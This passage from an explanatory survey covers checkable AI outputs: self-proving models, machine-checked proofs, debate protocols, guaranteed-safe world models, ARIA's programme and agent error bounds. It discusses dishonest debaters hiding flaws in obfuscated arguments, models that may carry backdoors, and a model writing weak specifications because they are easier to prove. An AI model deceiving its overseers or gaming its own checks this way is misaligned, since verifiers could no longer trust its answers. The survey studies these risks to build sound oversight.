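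In a redesigned test, Fable's preferences varied by 57 percentage points depending on the digits, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet marked. However, Fable refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals clustered on particular numbers, which made the result inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. An unmarked open model also shifted by 59 points. After Anthropic marked the other two Claude models, one of them began to show a shift as large as Fable's, without any refusals. Desyatirikov considers a watermark the better explanation but has not ruled out two others.

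## Checking each output with a proof, from 2024

A watermark can show that a model probably wrote a letter, and a proof of computation can show which model it was, but neither shows that the letter is right. For some questions, users can check the answer itself. Suppose a model claims that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, the largest whole number that divides both, is 6. It also supplies the equation

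6 = 3 × 30 − 84

The user checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30 and that 3 × 30 − 84 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides 3 × 30 − 84, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. The answer is therefore correct even if the model has a backdoor or guessed.

Developers have to recertify a model whenever they change it, and a guarantee that holds only on average doesn't show that any particular answer is correct. Checking a proof for each answer avoids both problems, but it requires a precise definition of a correct answer and proofs that are quick to check.

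### Self-proving models

Amit and colleagues study how to train models to supply such proofs, and call these models self-proving. The user runs a verifier, a program written for one kind of question. The model gives an answer y to a question x, and the verifier may send it further queries before accepting or rejecting y. The verifier must be complete and sound. Soundness here means that for every question x and every wrong answer y, no prover can make the verifier accept y with probability above s.

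This worst-case guarantee holds even against a prover that has read the verifier's code. For greatest common divisors, s is 0. The guarantee assumes that the verifier is correct, a condition Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan state in their lectures.

The model's own guarantee holds only on average. A model is β-self-proving if the verifier accepts its answers with probability at least β on questions from a stated distribution. At least a share β − s of its answers are then correct. If users start asking different questions, β may fall and the verifier would reject more answers, but soundness still limits the probability that it accepts a wrong answer to at most s.

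The limit s applies to the chance of accepting each wrong answer, but the share of accepted answers that are wrong can be much higher. Suppose s is 1% and a poor model is right on only 1% of questions. The verifier accepts the correct answers and may also accept 1% of the wrong ones, so about half of the accepted answers could be wrong. Repeating the check five times, with new random questions from the verifier each time, solves this by reducing s to one in ten billion.

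### Training a model to prove its answers

Amit and colleagues propose two training methods. In transcript learning, the developer collects exchanges in which the verifier accepted a correct answer, and trains the model to reproduce them token by token. On average, each update moves the model in a direction that makes an exact copy more likely. An exact copy convinces the verifier, and other proofs may too, so the model's chance of convincing the verifier is at least its probability of producing an exact copy. Training therefore raises a lower limit on that chance.

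Amit and colleagues prove that this succeeds under simplifying assumptions. One of these, about the shape of the training objective, doesn't generally hold for deep networks. In their theorem, the number of examples that suffices grows with the square of the proof's length.

Transcript learning needs a source of valid proofs. Euclid's algorithm provides them for greatest common divisors. For harder problems, the developer can sometimes construct the question from the proof. For example, factoring p − 1 for a given large prime p is generally hard, but the developer can easily choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. The model may then learn patterns in how the developer built the questions instead of a general skill.

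Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback doesn't need example proofs. The model attempts an answer and a proof, and training reinforces the attempt only if the verifier accepts it. A model that never produces an accepted proof would learn nothing, so Amit and colleagues start with a model that has already received some training through transcript learning.

They tested both methods on small language models with 6.3 million parameters, using pairs of numbers up to 10,000. These are the results on 1,000 new pairs:

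| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain transcript learning, nearly all of the model's answers were correct, but more than a third lacked a proof, so a user would have to discard them. Verifier feedback helped but took four million iterations, compared with 100,000 for transcript learning. Adding intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm to the training examples worked best. The resulting models could also prove answers for some pairs of numbers that need more steps than the examples showed.

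Euclid's algorithm solves this task exactly, so nobody needs a language model for it. The experiment shows that a model can learn to prove its answers, though each kind of question required a separately trained model. Developers have since trained large models with a similar method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Amit and colleagues count as an implementation of their own method. The grading program often compares an answer with a stored solution. Such a program can't check the answer to a new question, so it gives the model's users no soundness guarantee.

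### Machine-checked mathematics

Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) can check proofs on a very wide range of questions. A user writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes an early success with the four-colour theorem (four colours are enough for any map). The original 1976 proof relied on computer calculation. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a version of about 60,000 lines that Rocq could check.

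Language models have made much longer proofs possible. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) considers writing proofs one of the best uses of these models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can then try again.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*, Claude took 11 days to turn Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof into 13 million lines of code. Anthropic reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A separate program confirmed that the theorem matches the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library. These checks matter because Lean's kernel would also accept a proof that added a convenient axiom or proved a slightly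 different theorem.

Mathematicians had accepted Fermat's Last Theorem long before that. But the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, was still open when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof in November 2026. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation that develops Lean ran the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day. Since nobody can read a proof that long, this confidence depends on Lean's kernel being correct and on the formal statement matching the Riemann hypothesis.

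### Proofs about software

Proof assistants can also check claims about programs, such as the claim that a program never writes outside its own memory. Until recently, such proofs took years of expert work. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that verifying seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C code, took around 20 person-years.

Language models had begun to take over some of this work by 2025. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the software verification company Galois, describes how Claude completed many complex proof steps alone but needed an expert to guide the project. That year, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, whose automatic solver fills in many steps, but on only 27% in Lean. Zhe Ye and colleagues tested models on 189 Lean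 tasks. The best model wrote an adequate specification for about half of them but found valid proofs for fewer than 5%.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a far larger project from October 2026, in which Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic collaborated on it with the verification company Theorem. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the total length of the proofs and notes that the libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software.

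The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run code on many varied inputs and check for crashes. An input of 100 bytes has about 10^241 possible values, so testing can cover only a tiny fraction of them. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude turned the tests into mathematical specifications, then proved that 239 entry points, the places where a library receives data, will not crash under stated conditions. Rocq checked the proofs against the specifications, so nobody had to read them line by line.

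The proofs cover the instructions that a RISC-V processor executes, not the source code. РБК-Украина reports that the project found hundreds of bugs, including some that ordinary testing had missed for years. During decompression, a counter could fall below its minimum and cause a write outside the permitted memory. An error in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Claude also found a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files, and a logic error that let users bypass a restriction on loading files. It fixed bugs and wrote new proofs for the corrected code.

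Anthropic says that verified software can still have bugs, because each proof covers only particular properties, inputs and assumptions. For example, an image decoder that never crashes may still show the wrong picture. The proofs also apply only to single-threaded programs that include all their library code in one file and run in a modelled Linux environment. Most phones and servers use Arm or x86 processors, so they run different compiled code from the code that Claude verified.

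Google DeepMind proved a stronger property of the encryption code in the messaging app Signal, covering what the code computes and not just whether it crashes. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, DeepMind's Gemini agents drafted specifications for the encryption and 1.2 million lines of Lean to check the underlying mathematics. Another 5.3 million lines concern the individual instructions in a compiled Arm version of Signal's library. The proof doesn't cover the rest of the app or the phone.

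### The trusted base of a machine-checked proof

With a proof checker, users don't have to trust the model, but they still have to trust the kernel, the part of the checker that verifies proofs. According to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*, a bug in Lean's kernel in summer 2026 briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple number sequence. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages. Checking a proof with more than one version reduces the risk, because a bug in one is unlikely to occur in the others.

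A proof about source code also relies on the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the processor. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested widely used C compilers on random programs and found errors in all of them. CompCert, whose developers had used Rocq to prove that its translation preserves a program's behaviour, did far better. The wrong translations that Yang's team found in it came from parts that the proof did not cover.

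Anthropic and DeepMind avoided having to trust the compiler by proving claims about the compiled code. If the compiler had introduced an error that broke the specified property, the proof would have failed. But these proofs need an accurate model of the processor and operating system. In 2018, researchers published the Spectre attacks, which extract secrets by measuring how long certain operations take. Models that describe only the result of each instruction leave out these timing differences.

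Errors also occur where verified code interacts with unverified code. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems in 2017 and found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the proofs covered. In 2026, a researcher fuzzed a verified version of zlib, a compression library, and found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need in order to run. The specification, proof and program can also become inconsistent with each other. Help Net Security reports that the developers of FlashProve, which proves that a particular model produced a reply, don't promise that their paper, their Lean protocol and the running code all agree.

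### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The specification is often the weakest part of the trusted base. Suppose a hospital wants a program that sorts a list of waiting times. An engineer specifies that, for every input, the output L must satisfy

L[i] ≤ L[j] for all positions i < j

A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two entries in the wrong order. The proof is trivial and the kernel will accept it, even though the hospital gets an empty list.

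Requiring the output to be as long as the input rules out this program but allows one that returns only zeros. If the output must also contain the same set of values, a program can still turn 3, 5, 5 into 3, 3, 5. The usual specification therefore requires every value to appear as often in the output as in the input. It still doesn't specify how quickly the program must finish, or whether patients with equal waiting times should stay in their original order.

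Finding bugs with proofs can depend heavily on knowing what to prove. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Mythos 5 searched for 21 known logic bugs, which are violations of rules that a program should follow. Using a method based on informal correctness proofs, it found eight bugs when it had to infer the rules from the source code and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rules. With ordinary code review, it found 11 without the supplied rules and 20 with them. Some newer models could recall many of the older bugs, so the absolute numbers may be too high, but the model faced the same bugs with and without the supplied rules.

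If a model writes both the specification and the proof, it may produce a weak specification because that is easier to prove. Deriving specifications from existing tests, as Anthropic and Theorem did, makes this less likely but carries over any gaps in the tests. Engineers can also check on examples whether a specification accepts good outputs and rejects bad ones. The sorting specification would fail this check if someone tried an empty output. But such checks cover only the mistakes people think to include, and Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, points out that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use an application.

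### Debate between two provers

Some requirements, such as a file format or a policy on who may open a patient's record, already have precise rules, but nobody has formally defined when a patient's history justifies an operation. One response is to train the verifier as well as the prover, as in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021). *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) contrasts learned verifiers with the hand-written ones that self-proving models use. A learned verifier can judge questions that nobody has formalised, but its soundness then needs its own proof, which is usually infeasible for a large network.

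In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as an alternative. Two models defend opposing answers before a human judge, and training rewards the one that convinces the judge. Debate can be modeled as an interactive proof with two competing provers.

Suppose we want to know whether White can force a win from a certain chess position. A complete strategy has too many branches for anyone to read. In a debate, one model names White's best move, the other names Black's best reply, and they continue until the game ends, so the judge only has to look at one finished game. If both models play perfectly, the result of that game settles the question. Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous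 amount of time.

Perfect debaters could need just as much time. In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced doubly efficient debate, which keeps both the judge's and the honest debater's work manageable. Suppose a doctor could answer a question by making 10,000 small judgements about a patient's records and combining them by fixed rules. One debater writes out the whole process, including its prediction of each of the doctor's judgements. The other points to a step it considers wrong, and the doctor checks only that step. If the final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong too, and an honest opponent can find it by going through the process. A dishonest debater can't prevent this by using more computing power.

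The theorem assumes that such a process exists, that the debaters can carry it out and predict the doctor's judgements, and that she judges the disputed step correctly. If her judgements are partly random, it also assumes that small changes in their probabilities do not affect the final answer too much.

### Arguments whose flaw is hard to find

An honest debater may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to say where. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments. For example, let N be the product of two different secret primes, each several hundred digits long. A dishonest debater claims that N is prime. It divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of N into a million ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of N.

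Exactly one of these claims is false. Fast tests show that N isn't prime but don't reveal its factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them with ordinary computers. The honest opponent therefore can't point to the false claim, and a judge who checks one at random will almost certainly pick a true one. In this case the opponent could show the judge the result of a fast test, but other questions may have no such shortcut. Doubly efficient debate doesn't help either, because it assumes the honest side can carry out the whole process.

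*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a protocol in which the opponent doesn't have to locate the flaw. A prover splits its claim into smaller ones, and an estimator assigns each a probability of being true. The prover can then dispute a probability as too high or too low, and the debate moves to that smaller claim. In the example, the estimator can give each range a 999,999 in a million chance of containing no factor. These estimates imply one false claim on average, so they don't support the conclusion that N is prime. To show that an estimate is seriously wrong, the prover would have to know where the factor is.

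The guarantee requires the prover to have a stable argument, one whose conclusion stays the same when the probabilities change slightly. The argument about N isn't stable, because raising each probability by one in a million would reverse the conclusion. The prover therefore couldn't win with it even if N were prime. Some true claims may have only unstable arguments, and the theorem doesn't ensure that an honest prover can win when defending them.

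Experiments provide some support for debate with human judges. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories that they could not read in full. Those who saw a debate between two language models answered 88% correctly, compared with 60% for people who had only the question.

But this average doesn't show how a judge would do against the best possible dishonest debater. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes limits on average error from limits that hold for every strategy a prover might use, and examines people who make mistakes when checking a model's answers. The difference matters because debaters influence which step the judge sees. If the doctor would judge 99% of the 10,000 steps correctly, a dishonest debater needs to find only one of the 100 she would get wrong.

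## Guarantees relative to a model of the world, from 2024

A proof can establish that an image decoder never crashes, because a crash happens inside the computer. Whether a hospital's agent harms a patient by delaying a blood test depends on facts outside the program. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed writing those facts into the proof. Their framework, guaranteed safe AI, has three components:

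- a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which establishes how well the system meets the specification if the world model is right

The result is a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of a forbidden outcome. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each pair of a world model and a policy π, the system's rule for choosing actions. The verifier computes or bounds ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range. Ideally, the public would help decide what level of risk to permit.

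The framework doesn't restrict how developers build the system, so the policy can be a neural network that nobody understands. But the world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and be conservative where it can't be exact.

### A clinic with four states

Suppose an agent orders a test for each waiting patient and books treatment once the result is in. A patient who gets much worse before treatment becomes an emergency, which is the forbidden state. The world model gives these probabilities for the next day:

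| Today | Waiting | Result in | Treated | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 18% | 80% | 0% | 2% |
| Result in | 9% | 0% | 90% | 1% |

Patients with unclear results go back to waiting, and the treated and emergency states are final. The specification requires that a newly arrived patient have at most a 4% chance of becoming an emergency within three days.

The verifier works backwards. With one day left, the risk is 2% for a waiting patient and 1% for one with a result. With two days left, it is

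waiting: 2% + 18% × 2% + 80% × 1% = 3.16%

result in: 1% + 9% × 2% = 1.18%

With three days left, the risk for a waiting patient is 2% + 18% × 3.16% + 80% × 1.18%, or about 3.5%, so the agent meets the specification.

Now suppose the clinic's records don't show whether a waiting patient's daily risk is 2% or 4%. When the probabilities themselves are unknown, the uncertainty is called Knightian, and this is why a world model may return a set of distributions. The verifier has to assume the worst one. At 4% a day, the three-day risk is about 6%, and the agent fails.

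### Levels for each component

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The scales have different lengths, so the same number on two scales doesn't mean the same amount of safety.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
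| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardised tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from a template |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Formal logic in which neural networks define some concepts | Automated search for failures, guided by outputs |
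| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, all audited by people | The same search, also guided by internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
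| 9 | – | – | Proven upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

They consider verifiers at level 8 or above necessary for strong guarantees. The clinic's verifier is at level 9 or above, but its world model reaches only level 3, and only if experts have audited the percentages. A better verifier can't make up for a wrong percentage. One system can also mix levels, for instance by using a stronger model for its sensors than for the people it deals with.

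### Model checkers and shields

Probabilistic model checking automates the clinic calculation. The user describes the states and probabilities in a formal language and writes the specification in a logic that can express time limits. A program such as PRISM or Storm then computes the answer. In 2006, Marie Duflot and colleagues used PRISM to analyse how one Bluetooth device finds another. They covered over 17 billion possible starting states, split into 32 models of roughly three billion states each, and found that the expected wait for the first message is at most 2.57 seconds.

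Bluetooth devices follow rules that engineers wrote down, so the model could be close to exact. There are no such rules for patients, and a model of patients needs many more states. Each yes-or-no fact about a patient doubles the number of states, so 40 facts give about a trillion.

Model checking can also restrict an agent while it learns. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and repeats those that earn a reward, which is dangerous if some actions harm patients. A shield calculates the lowest risk the agent could still achieve after each available action, and blocks the action if that risk is too high. If the clinic's agent could also treat patients without a test, at a 6% risk of an emergency, a shield with a 4% limit would block this and allow the test. The agent could then learn freely among the remaining actions. In tests that Nils Jansen and colleagues published in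 2020, using the arcade game Pac-Man and simulated service robots, shielded agents needed far fewer practice rounds to learn.

Delgrange (2026) writes in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that current methods for verifying agents as they learn need an accurate, explicit model of everything relevant to safety, require full knowledge of how the environment behaves, or don't scale to large problems.

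### Certificates without a time limit

The shield's three-day window starts again each morning, so it doesn't limit the total risk of a long stay. A different kind of proof can do this. Give each state a number: 4% for waiting, 1.4% for result in, 0% for treated and 100% for emergency. If the expected number tomorrow is never higher than the number today, the probability of ever reaching the emergency state is at most the starting number. The two checks are

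waiting: 18% × 4% + 80% × 1.4% + 2% = 3.84%, which is below 4%

result in: 9% × 4% + 1% = 1.36%, which is below 1.4%

A waiting patient's risk is therefore at most 4%, however long she stays. Mathematicians call such an assignment of numbers a supermartingale. Checking one is much easier than finding one, so an untrusted program can do the search. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann proposes training neural networks to supply certificates when systems are too complicated for people to write the certificates by hand.

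In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues applied proofs about physical motion to ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for airliners related to ACAS Xu. They proved which advice is safe, given a model of how the aircraft move and how the pilot responds. They also found situations where the system itself conflicted with the theorem.

### Combining proofs with simulations

A full proof is often infeasible for a system with learned parts. Compositional verification divides the system into components, establishes a property of each, and proves that these properties together imply the desired property of the whole system. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to an emergency brake that uses three sensors to estimate the distance to the car ahead. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if that car is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees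 its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The third sensor, a camera with a learned model, has no guarantee.

The brake uses the median of the three estimates. If the radar and the laser are both within a given margin of the true distance, so is the median, even if the camera is completely wrong. A proof therefore covers the conditions in which both guarantees apply, and simulations are needed only for the other conditions.

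Suppose the proof covers 70% of driving situations, and 3,000 simulations of the other 30% produce no failures. The failure rate in those situations is at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence, and the overall rate is at most 0.03%. Spreading the same 3,000 simulations over all situations would only show that the overall rate is at most 0.1%. Vin and colleagues likewise got stronger guarantees for the brake and a drone than by testing each as a whole with the same amount of computation. These guarantees still depend on the simulator and on the manufacturers' claims.

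### Whether the model matches the world

If the daily risk is 2% in the clinic's model but 4% in reality, the proof is still valid, but the true three-day risk is 6%. Using a flawed model to choose actions makes this problem worse. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, note that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. In an example from Delgrange, a delivery robot finds a shortcut that its model rates as safe only because the robot has rarely been there and has never seen the forklifts that use it.

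Dalrymple and colleagues give several answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that the model should include its own uncertainty. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a policy proved to meet its specification for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ε = 0.1%, this bound is 99.7% for three steps and 37% for 1,000. The model can also include everything a person might plausibly do, without assigning probabilities, so that the proof must hold in every case. Accounting for uncertainty in these ways is honest, but it can make a guarantee vacuous. If the clinic knew only that the daily risk was between 0% and 50%, it could not guarantee a risk below 50%.

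They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model. This does not seem to follow, because a dangerous system needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee must cover every way of causing harm. The system's knowledge may also be stored in a network that no expert can audit.

Their final answer is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This helps accountability, since a regulator can dispute the clinic's figure of 2%. But an explicit assumption can still be false, and measuring the world may be harder than describing its laws. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that a proof about the physical world also needs detailed data on starting conditions, which nobody can collect for something as complicated as a human body. Dalrymple and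 colleagues concede that physics alone can't show whether a molecule is toxic, and would infer the missing facts from data. They also recommend checking during use whether observations still fit the model, and having a backup system take over if they don't.

### Whether anyone can specify harm

Even a perfect world model helps little if nobody can define the outcomes to avoid. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a starting definition of harm. Each outcome has a utility from 0 to 1, and a default utility represents what is normal in the situation. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome with utility below the default and a different action would have led to a better outcome.

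Suppose the clinic's agent books an operation late and the patient recovers with a utility of 0.5, when an earlier date would have given 0.9. The agent harmed her if the default is 0.8, but not if the clinic sets the default at 0.4 because long waits are common. Under this definition, the disagreement about harm becomes a disagreement about the default, which people still have to settle.

A measurable stand-in for harm, such as the number of complaints, can fail once a system optimises for it. The system might reduce complaints by making them harder to submit. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. People can also make mistakes when writing the specification, as in the sorting example.

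Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do. That is true of training, but people can judge test results case by case without a formal statement. Their better reply is that many useful specifications are narrow. Proving that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain pathogens doesn't require a general theory of harm. Engineers can also define a safe distance between cars even though they can't formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera.

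### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some critics argue that such proofs are impossible in principle. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that if a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. The earlier example of programs that delete a patient's file relied on the same kind of argument. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues concluded in 2021 that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligent system, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will harm people.

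The theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer for every program, but it allows proofs about particular programs. For example, a one-line proof shows that a program that ignores its input and always prints "call a doctor" never prescribes a drug. Larger programs can be verified too, such as seL4, an operating system kernel with thousands of lines of code.

A verifier, like a cautious guardrail, can avoid the theorem's limit by rejecting some safe programs. Developers then have to redesign those programs or find another proof. Gabriel Melo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025. They accept that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, and propose building models from operations that already have proofs.

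The theorem does not apply to many practical questions. The clinic has four states, so the calculation always finishes. Exact verification of a neural network with a fixed number of layers also finishes in principle, though it can take too long in practice. The theorem matters more for an agent that can write and run its own programs without limits on time or memory.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

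Dalrymple led an attempt to put the framework into practice at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) proposed building tools to apply the safety engineering used for critical infrastructure to the most advanced AI. ARIA planned to combine world models and proofs in a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents.

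The programme has £59 million and originally had three parts: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning, and applications. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 theory projects, including one led by Alessandro Abate at Oxford on certifying AI agents and one led by Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham on supermartingale certificates. For one of the applications, a team from the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved.

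In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine learning part, for which it had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation, and moved the money to the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. ARIA later dropped the planned second phase of applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, fast progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

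ARIA's *Funding opportunities* describes a £20 million call for three to six teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, which other experts will then try to break. Dalrymple says he favours such work because it is urgent and gives faster feedback. The world model is also much easier to write for this software, because a processor follows a published design, unlike a patient or a power grid. Success with security software would therefore be little evidence that the original proposal can work in a hospital. Ammann intends to extend the work to areas such as energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, but the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

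## How errors combine over an agent's steps, from 2025

The clinic's world model gives a probability for every change in a patient's state, so a verifier can compute her risk over three days. A hospital that buys an agent built on a language model usually has no such world model. It may know only how reliable each step is, for example that the agent interprets 99% of blood results correctly, and want to know how often the agent will complete a 100-step task without an error. If every step is 99% reliable, that rate can be anywhere from 0% to 99%, depending on how the errors at different steps are related.

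### Independent steps and time horizons

If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one failed step ruins the task, an agent completes a task of m steps with probability p^m. At 99% per step, it completes 37% of 100-step tasks. To complete 90% of 1,000-step tasks, it needs a success rate of about 99.99% per step.

The constant-hazard model applies the same idea to time. The agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, so it completes a task of length t with probability e^(−λt), where λ is its failure rate. Toby Ord, a philosopher, proposed this model in 2025 to explain results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs for it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. With a constant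 hazard, the 80% horizon is ln(1/0.8) / ln(1/0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon.

On its original suite of tasks, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. A constant hazard would have given an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes.

One possible reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If an agent failed almost immediately on a quarter of the tasks of every length and rarely failed on the rest, its 80% horizon would be close to zero, however long its 50% horizon was. A hospital therefore can't use the 50% horizon to work out which tasks an agent will complete 80% or 99% of the time. METR estimates both horizons by fitting a curve to test results, so neither is a guarantee.

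### Bounds without independence

A guarantee for the whole task doesn't have to assume independence. By the union bound, the chance of a failure somewhere in m steps of reliability p is at most m(1 − p). The task also can't succeed more often than any single step does. Together, these limits give the Fréchet bounds:

max( 0, 1 − m(1 − p) ) ≤ P(all m steps succeed) ≤ p

For a given number of failed steps, an agent completes the fewest tasks when no task has more than one failure, and the most when all the failures fall in the same few tasks.

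| Steps | Reliability per step | Lower bound | If independent | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 90.4% | 99% |
| 100 | 99% | 0% | 36.6% | 99% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 90% | 90.5% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0% | 36.8% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.99% | 90% | 90.5% | 99.99% |

The lower bound is vacuous when m(1 − p) is 1 or more, that is, when the agent averages at least one error per task. When errors are much rarer than that, the bound is almost as high as the figure for independent steps. A hospital that needs 90% reliability over the whole task therefore gains little by assuming independence, and the difficult part is getting each step to 99.99% reliability.

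Multiplying is also valid for dependent steps if each step's guarantee is conditional on the earlier ones. If every step succeeds with probability at least p, given that all the steps before it succeeded, a task of m steps succeeds with probability at least p^m. Privacy budgets add up for a similar reason, since each release's guarantee holds whatever the earlier releases revealed.

Testing a step in isolation doesn't provide such a guarantee. The hospital may have measured the 99% on results from last year's blood tests, which doctors chose. The agent will interpret results from tests it chose itself, and these results may be harder to interpret. Both the union bound and the product require the step's reliability on the cases that the agent reaches.

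### Calibrated steps, miscalibrated tasks

Some agents state how confident they are in each step. Even if these figures are calibrated, multiplying them may not give a calibrated probability for the whole task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a short counterexample.

Suppose an agent takes two steps, states 50% confidence in each, and a single toss of a fair coin determines whether they succeed. If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, each succeeds half the time, so the stated confidence is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two confidences gives 25%, but the task succeeds 50% of the time. If instead the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, each confidence is still calibrated and the product is still 25%, but the task never succeeds.

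In a hospital, the coin could be the format of a patient's record. If half the records are in an old format that the agent misreads at every step, its errors will fall on the same patients. For two steps with reliabilities p₁ and p₂, the exact probability is

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) )

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. It is 1 in the first version of the example and −1 in the second. With more than two steps, even the correlations between all pairs don't determine the answer.

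The probability that each step succeeds, given that all earlier steps did, would determine the probability that the whole task succeeds, but it is hard to measure late in a long task. To estimate the reliability of step 501 after 500 successful steps, the hospital needs runs that got that far without an error. If each step succeeded 99% of the time and failures were independent, about 66 of every 10,000 runs would get that far.

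### Measurements on real trajectories

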